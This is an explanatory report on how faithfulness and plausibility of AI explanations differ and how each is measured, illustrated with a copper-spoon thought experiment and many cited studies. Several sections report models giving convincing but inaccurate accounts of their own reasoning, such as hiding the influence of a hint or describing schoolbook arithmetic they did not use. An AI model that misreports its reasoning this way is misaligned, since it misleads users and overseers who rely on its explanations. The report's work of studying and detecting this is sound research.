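# Faithfulness and Plausibility: Two Criteria for Judging a Model's Explanations

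## What is the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one?

An explanation is any account of why an AI model gave a particular output, such as a few highlighted words, a paragraph of prose or a worked proof. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define both terms in nearly these words in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP).

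People want explanations because a modern language model computes its output through too many numerical operations for anyone to simply read. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and this belief has legal consequences. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst case, worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

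A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, while a plausible one is convincing to the reader. Most of the confusion in the field comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

### Forms of explanation

Explanations take quite different forms, and both criteria apply to all of them. One form, the highlight, marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which gives each word or word piece in the input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. One way to get a score is to delete the word and measure how much the output changes.

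A self-explanation is a language model's explanation, in words, of its own output. In a predict-then-explain system, as Sun describes it, the model first produces an answer and then generates an explanation from both the question and the answer. In an explain-then-predict system, the model generates the explanation first and uses it as an input to the answer.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to improve performance on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, so its use as an explanation is somewhat incidental.

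An entailment tree is a proof in ordinary sentences, in which premises combine step by step into the answer. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) built 1,840 such trees for grade-school science questions and trained models to write more. One machine-written tree explains why cheese in the fridge will not melt: a refrigerator keeps things cold, the cheese is in the refrigerator, so the cheese stays cold, and cold objects do not melt in the cold. Because the models received the correct answer as part of the input, their trees show how the answer follows from known facts but cannot record how a model found it.

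### The copper spoon

Suppose two language models receive the same multiple-choice question. One end of a copper spoon rests in a bowl of hot soup; does the handle get warm? The options are "yes" and "no", in that order. Both models answer "yes", and both print the same entailment tree:

- Copper is a metal, and metals conduct heat. Therefore copper conducts heat.
- Copper conducts heat, and one end of the copper spoon is in hot soup. Therefore the handle gets warm.

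One of them, the premise model, used those premises to reach "yes". The other, the position model, picked the first option in the list and wrote the tree afterwards.

The two texts match word for word, so any given reader must find them equally plausible. They differ in faithfulness because the tree describes what happened in the premise model but nothing that led the position model to its answer.

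Changing the question shows how the two models differ, but rereading the tree does not. If "no" comes first in the list, the position model answers "no" while the premise model still answers "yes". If the spoon is wooden, only the premise model changes its answer.

Changing the reader can change how plausible the tree is, but not how faithful it is to each model. A child who does not know that copper is a metal may find the tree unconvincing, and a physicist may want to know how long the spoon has been in the soup.

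The position model is a caricature, but real programs can write proofs for answers they are given. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) describe a question-answering system that supports its answers with entailment trees. To collect examples of bad proofs for training, they ran an early version on three wrong options for each of 1,313 science questions and got 3,939 proofs of false statements. One of their examples is that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. A generator like this produces a tree for whichever answer it receives, so the tree's existence is no evidence of how the answer was chosen.

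### The four combinations

An explanation can meet either criterion without the other, which gives four cases. The spoon supplies one of each.

| | Convincing to most readers | Unconvincing to most readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The premise model prints the tree about copper and metals. | The position model prints: "I chose yes because it was the first option." |
| **Unfaithful** | The position model prints the tree about copper and metals. | The position model prints: "Soup is salty, and salt warms handles." |

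The lower left cell is the one that worries people, and there are measured examples of it. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports on highlights drawn from attention weights, the numbers inside a model that set how much each word contributes to a later stage of the computation. People judged the highlights from one trained model sensible 93.3% of the time, but the highlights pointed to the wrong words. Finding the word with the most influence on the output took about 17 tries on average when going by the attention weights, which was worse than the random baseline.

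*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a much larger language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computed sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. People who learned that method would find the explanation plausible.

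The upper right cell, for explanations that are faithful but implausible, is easier to overlook. "I chose yes because it was the first option" is a bad reason for an answer about spoons, but it accurately reports how the model chose, and a faithful account of bad reasoning should look bad. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, go further and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a fault in the model. They give the example of a model that predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem. If the model really computes this, it probably picked up noise in its training data.

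That inference is often sound, but not always. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a model may solve a problem validly with an algorithm that people find unintuitive. In the addition case, a faithful account of 36 + 59 would mention rough lookups near 36 and near 60, which sounds like a strange way to add but works. The oddness of an explanation is therefore not enough to establish whether the model is broken or its method is just unfamiliar.

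### Correct answers, valid arguments and causes

Both criteria are separate from whether the answer is right. The position model gets the spoon question right by luck. If the options had been in the other order, it would have answered "no", and "I chose no because it was the first option" would be a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Developers need this kind of explanation when they look for errors.

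Explanations of wrong answers can also be plausible. *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations for image classifiers, found that participants judged 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) calls plausibility and faithfulness orthogonal. It adopts a definition from later work by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

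Validity is a further property. An explanation is valid if its stated reasons support its conclusion, regardless of who or what produced them. Dalvi and colleagues count an entailment tree as valid if every sentence above the bottom row follows from the sentences directly beneath it. The copper tree is valid for both models because validity depends only on the sentences. The rabbit proof is also valid, despite its false premise, because if all animals had six legs, a rabbit would have six legs. Tafjord and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a chain of reasoning valid only if its premises are also true.

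A tree can be invalid even when its premises are true. One tree that Dalvi and colleagues examined started from the premises that a person is in a dark room and that another person is looking into it, and concluded that the person outside could see the one inside. Both premises were acceptable, but the conclusion did not follow. A hurried reader might still accept it, because an argument can convince people without being valid.

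Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" differently, to mean that the answer follows from the reasoning, which is called validity above. They call a chain "truthful" if it reflects the system's own beliefs, and they count the system as believing a sentence if it answers "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true.

Their system is nonetheless an instructive case for faithfulness in the ordinary sense, because the proof takes part in choosing the answer. Entailer gives each candidate answer *H* a direct score, *s*_d(*H*), which is the model's immediate confidence that *H* is true. It also searches for premises *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that might entail *H*, and computes a proof score:

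*s*_r(*H*) = *s*(*p*₁) × *s*(*p*₂) × … × *s*_e

Here *s*(*p*ᵢ) is the score of each premise and *s*_e is the model's confidence that the premises entail *H*. The overall score of *H* is the larger of *s*_d and *s*_r, and the system returns the candidate with the highest overall score. In the spoon example, with invented premise scores of 0.98 and 0.97 and a step score of 0.99, the proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94. If the direct score for "the handle gets warm" was 0.90, the proof raised the candidate's overall score and may have determined which candidate the system returned. A direct score of 0.96 would already exceed the proof score, so the proof would not change the overall score.

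The tree for the winning proof is therefore a fairly faithful account of how the system as a whole selected its answer, but it doesn't explain why the neural network inside the system gave "metals conduct heat" a score of 0.97. Faithfulness is always relative to a particular process, and an explanation may describe a system's overall procedure well without describing the processes inside it.

These distinctions rest on an old one between a reason that justifies a belief and a reason that caused it. The fact that metals conduct heat justifies the belief that the handle gets warm, even for someone who never thought of that fact. Whether it caused a particular answer depends on how that answer was produced, and it did not cause the position model's answer. An explanation written to support an answer already reached on other grounds is a post-hoc rationalization, though its reasons may still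 justify the answer very well.

People also give plausible explanations that aren't faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, cite the computer scientist Mark Riedl's description of human rationalization as inventing a story that plausibly justifies our actions, even if it does not accurately reconstruct the neural processes behind them. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. For example, a shopper may give sensible reasons for choosing a product when something in the surroundings led to the choice.

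A justification can be useful even when it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument and learn about the patient from it, but will be misled about how the model works. The model might copy the wrong case next time and explain that diagnosis just as fluently.

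Timing is an unreliable way to tell the two kinds of reason apart. An explanation written after the answer can report the true cause, as the position model's admission does, and a chain of thought written before the answer may still be a rationalization if the model's computation had effectively fixed the answer before the reasoning began.

### Where the terms come from

Researchers drew this distinction before they had settled on names for it. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated "descriptive" explanations from "persuasive" ones. Both are simple models that approximate complicated ones, such as a decision tree that approximates a neural network. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, and Herman notes that others call such high-fidelity explanations "faithful". A persuasive explanation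 gives up some fidelity to suit its audience. For example, one might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut everything below level 10 so that a person can understand it. The shorter tree is easier to accept but describes the model less well.

The word "plausible" entered the discussion through a dispute about attention weights. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation, partly because they could find very different attention weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged. If two incompatible sets of weights go with the same output, they reasoned, neither can be relied on as the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on whether one wants plausible explanations, faithful ones, or both. In their view, someone who wants a plausible rationale can accept that others exist, but someone who wants a faithful one, the one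 true link between input and output, should be worried. On some tasks, they were able to train models that imitated the original predictions with different attention weights. These alternative weights usually did badly when used to guide a simpler model, so the original ones did carry some information.

The following year, Jacovi and Goldberg drew on both papers to argue that researchers should keep the two criteria separate and state which one they are evaluating. They also argued against using human judgement to test faithfulness. They thought strict faithfulness was probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must depart from it on some inputs. They called for a graded notion under which an explanation can be faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Their further paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social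 Attribution* (2020), redefines faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model, which makes the distinction between justifying and causing central.

Researchers have never fully settled on the vocabulary. Some call plausibility "persuasiveness", and *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) uses "persuasibility". Definitions also vary a little. Pinto and Paquette define a plausible explanation as one that fits human intuition, and Sun defines it as one that appears coherent and understandable. An explanation can have these qualities without being convincing. For example, "I chose yes because it was the first option" is easy to understand but wouldn't persuade anyone that the handle is warm.

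Faithfulness is also called "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" and sometimes "transparency". When the explanation is itself a small model, "fidelity" often means only how often its outputs match those of the original model, which is a weaker condition than working by the same process. Rizzo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that separates pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. The classifier might use anatomy, such as stripes and gills, or scenery, such as savanna and river. If every zebra in the test stands on grass and every salmon swims in water, a small model that uses anatomy will agree perfectly with an original that uses scenery, but it will be wrong about how the original works.

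Research on summarization and document search also uses "faithful", but in an unrelated sense, to describe a text that adds nothing its source document does not support. The rest of this report does not use that sense, because a summary can be true to its source even if nobody knows how the model composed it.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain of thought

The phrase "accurately reflects the process" is imprecise, and Barez and colleagues broke it into four requirements for a chain of thought. In their running example, a model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Its written steps compute the third side as 13 cm and add the three sides to get 30 cm.

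Causal relevance concerns the individual steps. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the model's answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the reasoning shown. Suppose the prompt for the triangle also contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may copy this sum into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. If it does, the answer isn't really based on the geometry shown.

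Completeness requires the explanation to disclose every critical cause. Barez and colleagues ask for a simplified causal model that leaves out nothing important, not a line of text for each internal operation, which would be infeasible. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is incomplete by this standard because it omits the lookups.

Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal setting, the law.

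The position model's copper tree meets only one of the four requirements, soundness. Negating "metals conduct heat" would not change the model's answer, the answer does not depend on the tree, and the tree leaves out the order of the options, which was the answer's only cause. A more realistic model would probably use the premises but also favor whichever option comes first. Its tree would be relevant and the answer would partly depend on it, but the explanation would still be incomplete.

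Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four properties jointly necessary. These statements contradict each other as written, and the first is more accurate. Suppose the position model writes, as its chain of thought, "The first option is yes, and I answer with the first option", and that rule really does drive its answer. The text meets the requirements of relevance, dependence and completeness, but not soundness. If soundness were necessary, this exact description of the model would count as unfaithful, and no explanation of a badly reasoning model could be faithful. An explanation needs relevance, dependence and completeness to describe the process that produced an answer, while soundness is a requirement on the process itself.

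## Why do human ratings of an explanation measure plausibility?

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them, because the method is cheap and people are the intended readers. A rater usually sees the input, the model's answer and the explanation, but not the computation that produced the answer, which limits what the rating can measure.

### The argument from identical texts

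A rater's score depends on the input *x*, the answer *y* and the explanation *e*, plus some noise from mood or fatigue, so apart from that noise it is a function *r*(*x*, *y*, *e*). Faithfulness also depends on the process *p* that led from the input to the answer, so it is a function *f*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *p*).

The two models in the copper-spoon example share *x*, *y* and *e* but differ in *p*, so *r* must be the same for both even though *f* differs. A high score would overstate the faithfulness of one model's explanation, and a low score would understate the other's. Better instructions or more raters would not help, because the raters still would not see *p*. Asking them to rate "faithfulness" instead of "convincingness" would not help either, because they would have the same evidence and could only report how much the text looks like a record of real reasoning.

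A premise of the argument is that different processes can produce the same text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One program might compute each number from all the earlier ones, so that the last is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Another might use a direct formula, which gives 252 ÷ 6 = 42 without using the earlier numbers. Both print the same list, so nobody could tell from the list which program wrote it.

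Real models produce texts that are nearly as uninformative. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice math problem, and it wrongly answered E. When they asked again with a remark from the user suggesting that the answer was B, the model wrote a clean derivation of B that never mentioned the remark. They judged the derivation indistinguishable from genuine reasoning. It might have been genuine, since the model's answers vary between attempts and a fresh attempt without any hint solved 59% of the problems they collected in this way. A reader therefore can't tell from the derivation whether the hint mattered.

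A model's ratings can still correlate with its faithfulness if its unfaithful explanations tend to be badly written. But researchers would need a test that doesn't rely on ratings to show this, and the correlation could disappear as soon as the model learned to write better.

### Gold labels and user performance

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using human judgement to assess faithfulness. They say that people who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. This goes slightly too far, because a person might know one fact about a model, such as that it favors the first option, and use it to reject an explanation without understanding anything else about the model. They would have to learn that fact from experiments on the model, though, not from its explanations.

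Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines also rule out gold labels, which bring in human judgement less visibly. Annotators mark the words that justify the correct answer, and researchers then check how well a model's highlights match them. Suppose the annotators mark "dull" and "lifeless" in the film review "a dull, lifeless sequel", but the classifier has learned that sequels get bad reviews and relies on the word "sequel". An accurate highlight would mark "sequel" and match none of the annotators' words, while an inaccurate one that marked "dull" would score well. In their terms, the labels carry human priors about what the model should do. The labels are also of little use when the model is wrong, since annotators have marked the reasons for a different answer.

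If people perform better with an explanation than without one, that doesn't show the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point with an imaginary system that explains its answers with a heat map, which scores every word and punctuation mark. The heat map highlights random content words when the system's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more sensible, so they trust those answers more and make better decisions.

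Suppose the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. A user who accepts answers with highlighted words and reverses those with highlighted commas gets all 100 right, even though the highlights don't reflect which words the model used. A green light for right answers and a red light for wrong ones would help just as much, though it clearly wouldn't explain the model's reasoning.

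The link between sensible highlights and right answers can be imperfect and still help the user. If the heat map highlights content words for 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the same user gets 72 + 12 = 84. Jacovi and Goldberg write that any degree of correlation will improve performance, which is slightly too strong. At 90% and 80%, the user gets 72 + 4 = 76 and would have done better to ignore the heat map. But they are still right that better performance shows that plausibility correlates with correctness, which can happen at any level of faithfulness.

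### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

The identical-texts argument shows that readers can't always recover the process from the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested one part of how well readers do this in practice, namely whether they can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one.

They took 15 grade-school math problems and had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write a chain of thought for each. To find the influences, they chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. If *M* is the model, *q* the problem and *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁ the sentences before the target *s*ₜ, then *s*ₜ depends on an earlier sentence *s*𝒸 when

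*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*𝒸)

where ≉ means that the two outputs differ in meaning. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which they always choose the most probable next word or word piece, so random sampling could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and they left out everything in between.

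They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed the problem, the chain of thought up to the target and four marked sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, it also showed how the changed target would begin. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the top scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. They spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, and spending longer wasn't associated with better answers.

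Pooling the answers helped somewhat. The most popular choice was correct on 20 of the 50 questions, or 40% (the paper's abstract gives 42%), while guessing would get 12 or 13. Accuracy was no higher when agreement was stronger. It was also 40% on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, so a reading that most people share can easily be wrong.

Participants also scored very differently on the two models' texts: 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's, clearly above chance, and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, below chance. The below-chance score suggests that something in Qwen-3's texts drew people toward the wrong sentences. Because the test covered only two models and easy arithmetic, the 29% average may not hold for other texts.

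### What deleting a sentence can establish

One of the questions shows how hard the task was. The problem is about James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that remark the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Another option, an earlier sentence that restates the problem, looks like the obvious choice because it includes the 60 meters. But the model writes much the same target when that sentence is removed, presumably because it can still get the figure from the problem itself.

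The deletion shows that the remark affected what the model wrote next in that context, but not that it affected the final answer. Levy and colleagues compared single sentences, not final answers, and the model may have taken up the sprint length one sentence later. At temperature 0, a tiny shift in probability between two nearly tied openings is also enough to produce a different sentence.

A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the information may be available elsewhere. If two sentences both give the sprint length, the model can do without either one but perhaps not without both. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem inside the model. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12, perhaps because it had several ways to reach that answer. Barez and colleagues also warn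 that the model might never have written the edited chain itself, so its behavior may change because the text is strange rather than because the missing step was important.

So some of the participants' mistakes are not misreadings. Someone who picks the restatement in the James question has correctly found where the chain of thought gives the sprint length, and is wrong only about what happens without it. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that people misunderstand a model's reasoning in general. It is still good evidence that people mistake the logical connections in a text for causal ones, and their ratings of the text will reflect the same mistake.

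### What a reader can detect

Readers can sometimes tell from the text alone that an explanation is unfaithful. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly computes a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter. The 13 can't have come from the written calculation, so the text leaves out part of the process. A chain of thought that argues for one option and then selects another gives similar evidence.

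A bad argument alone does not show that an explanation is unfaithful, because the model may really have reasoned badly. The triangle explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness because its steps do not lead to the model's answer, so something else must have produced that answer.

The same check can't show that an explanation is faithful. Barez and colleagues note that a model's chain of thought can be coherent even when the model takes an unstated shortcut, and the only methods they list for detecting the shortcut look inside the model. A text without visible slips is therefore very weak evidence of faithfulness. If one in ten unfaithful texts contained a slip and no faithful text did, finding none would raise a 50% estimate of faithfulness to about 53%. If the model never made visible slips, finding none would not raise the estimate at all.

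*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless bases a large set of faithfulness labels on what readers can see. Two experts in language-model reasoning judged more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, looking for eight warning signs. The most common were skipped steps (24% of the signs) and explanations that selectively favored one answer (20%). Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the internal reasoning can't be observed and treat the visible signs as a practical substitute.

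The two experts agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 100 for perfect agreement, ranged from 81 to 97 across the four subject areas. High agreement is unsurprising because kappa was calculated after the experts had discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they could not resolve. It shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but two people who consistently look for skipped steps would also agree that a model skipped a step if it had computed the step and only left it out of its written explanation.

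The labels may also partly reflect whether the answer was right. In the published data, Angdembay and colleagues found that 233 of the 340 "unfaithful" labels, or 69%, were on chains with wrong answers. The experts labeled 45% of the wrong-answer chains unfaithful but only 14% of the right-answer ones. Counts in Shen and colleagues' own paper show a smaller gap in the same direction, 52% against 23%. Models may be less faithful when they are wrong. But the experts could plausibly see which answers were wrong, as Angdembay and colleagues point out, and any argument for an answer known to be wrong looks contrived. The labels alone aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

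### Expertise and access to the model

Participants with relevant backgrounds did no better than the others in Levy and colleagues' experiment. Those with a background in science or engineering scored 28%, and those without one scored 30%. Participants already familiar with chains of thought scored 29%, and those who were not scored 30%. These participants may not have been experts on language models, so the result is only weak evidence about specialists. The identical-texts argument applies to specialists too, because it doesn't depend on the rater's skill.

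Experts are better at spotting errors in explanations. A mathematician, for example, will notice an impossible value that a layperson accepts. But expertise may not make people more cautious about explanations without obvious errors. Jacovi and Goldberg cite 2019 work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations.

Access to the model helps more because it supplies the missing evidence about *p*. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation that gave 0.8 for a cosine and 4 for the result. A reader with a calculator could discover that the 0.8 was wrong, but could not tell whether the error was accidental. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead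 to 4.

Someone who has seen such a trace, or who has rerun the model without the hint, can make an informed judgement about faithfulness. That judgement is only as reliable as the experiment it is based on, and the wording of the explanation only states the claim that the experiment tests.

### Grading the reasoning step by step

People also grade reasoning on a large scale to train reward models, which score another model's outputs so that developers can select or reinforce the better ones. Graders go through a solution one step at a time, which looks much more like inspecting how the model reasoned than giving a single overall rating does.

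In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed graders a math problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Both criteria are about the mathematics, and a grader would apply them the same way to a student's solution.

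Graders do catch errors that checking final answers misses. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on whether its answers were right with a model trained to imitate human solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But graders found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

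One faulty solution concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and correctly answers 12 masks for two days. The quoted statement is nonsense, and the graders were right to fail the solution. Yet the model may well have multiplied 6 by 2 to get its answer, in which case the written arithmetic is a fair record of what it did. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning.

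Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 such grades on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Graders, who knew the correct final answer, marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The reward model trained on these grades estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. For example, five steps at 0.98 and one at 0.40 give 0.98⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 0.36. When the researchers used this score to choose among many solutions to each problem, the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, more often than with a reward model trained only on final answers.

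These grades measure validity, in the stricter sense that also requires each step to be true, but only as well as the graders can check the steps. Lightman and colleagues admitted only graders who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, and kept testing them afterwards. When a grader can't check a step and passes it because it sounds right, the grade measures plausibility instead.

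Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding each step encourages models to follow a process that humans endorse. It might, but their experiment could not test this, because they used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The reward model's score depends only on the problem and the written solution, so two models that write the same solution get the same score even if their computations differ. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list "faithfulness bias" as a recurring fault of reward models and attribute it to the gap between the score that training optimizes and the real quality of the reasoning.

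## How is plausibility measured?

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people what they think of an explanation, by computing how closely it matches one that people produced, or by having a language model judge it instead. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) treats direct human judgement as plausibility in the broad sense, and the computed match as a narrower, cheaper approximation. It cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods from 2014 to 2020. Of the 181 papers with any quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

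### Asking people

Most studies use a rating scale. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to rate six explanations of predictions about whether a telecom customer would leave. Participants answered eight questions about each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "How understandable is the explanation overall?" Another, labeled faithfulness, was "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" Answers to this last question can measure only how faithful the explanation looked to participants.

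In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead had raters score five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. The trust statement reads "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." Someone could understand an explanation and still distrust it, so two studies that both report plausibility may have measured different things.

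Other studies collect ratings of the answer and use them to infer the effect of the explanation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 commonsense questions, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. Raters saw each answer with a machine-written argument for it, an argument against it, or both, and judged its plausibility on a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely or very likely. Five people rated each combination, for a total of 3,000 ratings. An argument counts as convincing if it changes the average rating from what the answer gets on its own. Arguments for incorrect answers raised the average by about 0.46 points. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so part of any shift could reflect a different group of raters.

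Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 participants to rate their trust in an AI's answers from 1 to 7. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions, 10 with a correct answer and 30 with a wrong one, and every answer came with an explanation. Participants also said what their rating was based on, such as the explanation or their prior knowledge. This helps because a trust rating alone doesn't separate the effects of the two. When participants relied on the explanation, their average trust rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

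A preference vote avoids a problem with rating scales, which is that one person's 4 may be another's 5. Before their main study, Palta and colleagues showed four annotators explanations by four language models and had them choose the one that best explained why an answer was plausible or implausible and "was also the most believable". GPT-4o won the most votes, but the annotators found the choice hard because the explanations were so similar. Because the question combined two criteria, a vote doesn't show which one decided it. A vote also only ranks the candidates, so the winner may still be unconvincing.

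Averages can hide disagreement in any of these designs. Five ratings of 3 have the same mean as the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, but only the first set shows that everyone found the explanation middling. Researchers can report agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. They can also screen the raters. *ACORN* (2024), a collection of rated explanations for commonsense questions, used 28 people chosen after a qualification test and trial rounds. Screening probably makes the ratings more consistent but the raters less like ordinary readers.

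### Overlap with human highlights

For highlights, researchers can collect gold labels once and score any number of models against them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with such labels and defined the standard scores. Let *H* be the set of words that people marked and *M* the set that the model marked. Intersection-over-union (IOU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

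IOU = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H* ∪ *M*|

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that people also marked, with recall, the share of people's words that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people mark words 3 to 6 of a sentence and the model marks words 5 to 7. The two selections share words 5 and 6 and together cover words 3 to 7, so IOU is 2/5 = 0.40. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4, which gives a token F1 of 0.57.

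The benchmark counts a highlighted passage as a match if its IOU with a human passage exceeds 0.5, then reports an F1 score computed from the matches rather than the IOU itself. The model's highlight has an IOU of 0.40, so it gets no credit, even though it includes half of the words the human highlighted.

For models that score every word instead of marking a few, the benchmark uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It lowers a threshold through the scores, marking one more word at each step, and plots precision against recall. Suppose the model in the example ranks the words 5, 6, 7, 3, 4 and then the rest. The four human-marked words are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, where precision is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.80. Each adds a quarter to recall, so the area, computed in steps, is the average of the four precisions, about 0.89. The same model gets 0, 0.57 or 0.89 depending on the metric.

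The choice of metric can even determine whether a change in training appears to improve or reduce plausibility. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a hate-speech classifier scored 0.141 on IOU F1 and 0.745 on AUPRC when it learned from the words most annotators had marked. When it learned from the words any annotator had marked, its IOU F1 rose to 0.495 and its AUPRC fell to 0.239.

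A perfect score isn't a sensible target either, because human annotators don't fully agree with each other. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' highlights with either the majority's highlights or existing ones, and the average token F1 ranged from 0.62 for questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking. A model that scores 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions is therefore about as close to the reference as a person is. In some datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to support the answer but not all of it, so a model that highlights other good evidence loses precision.

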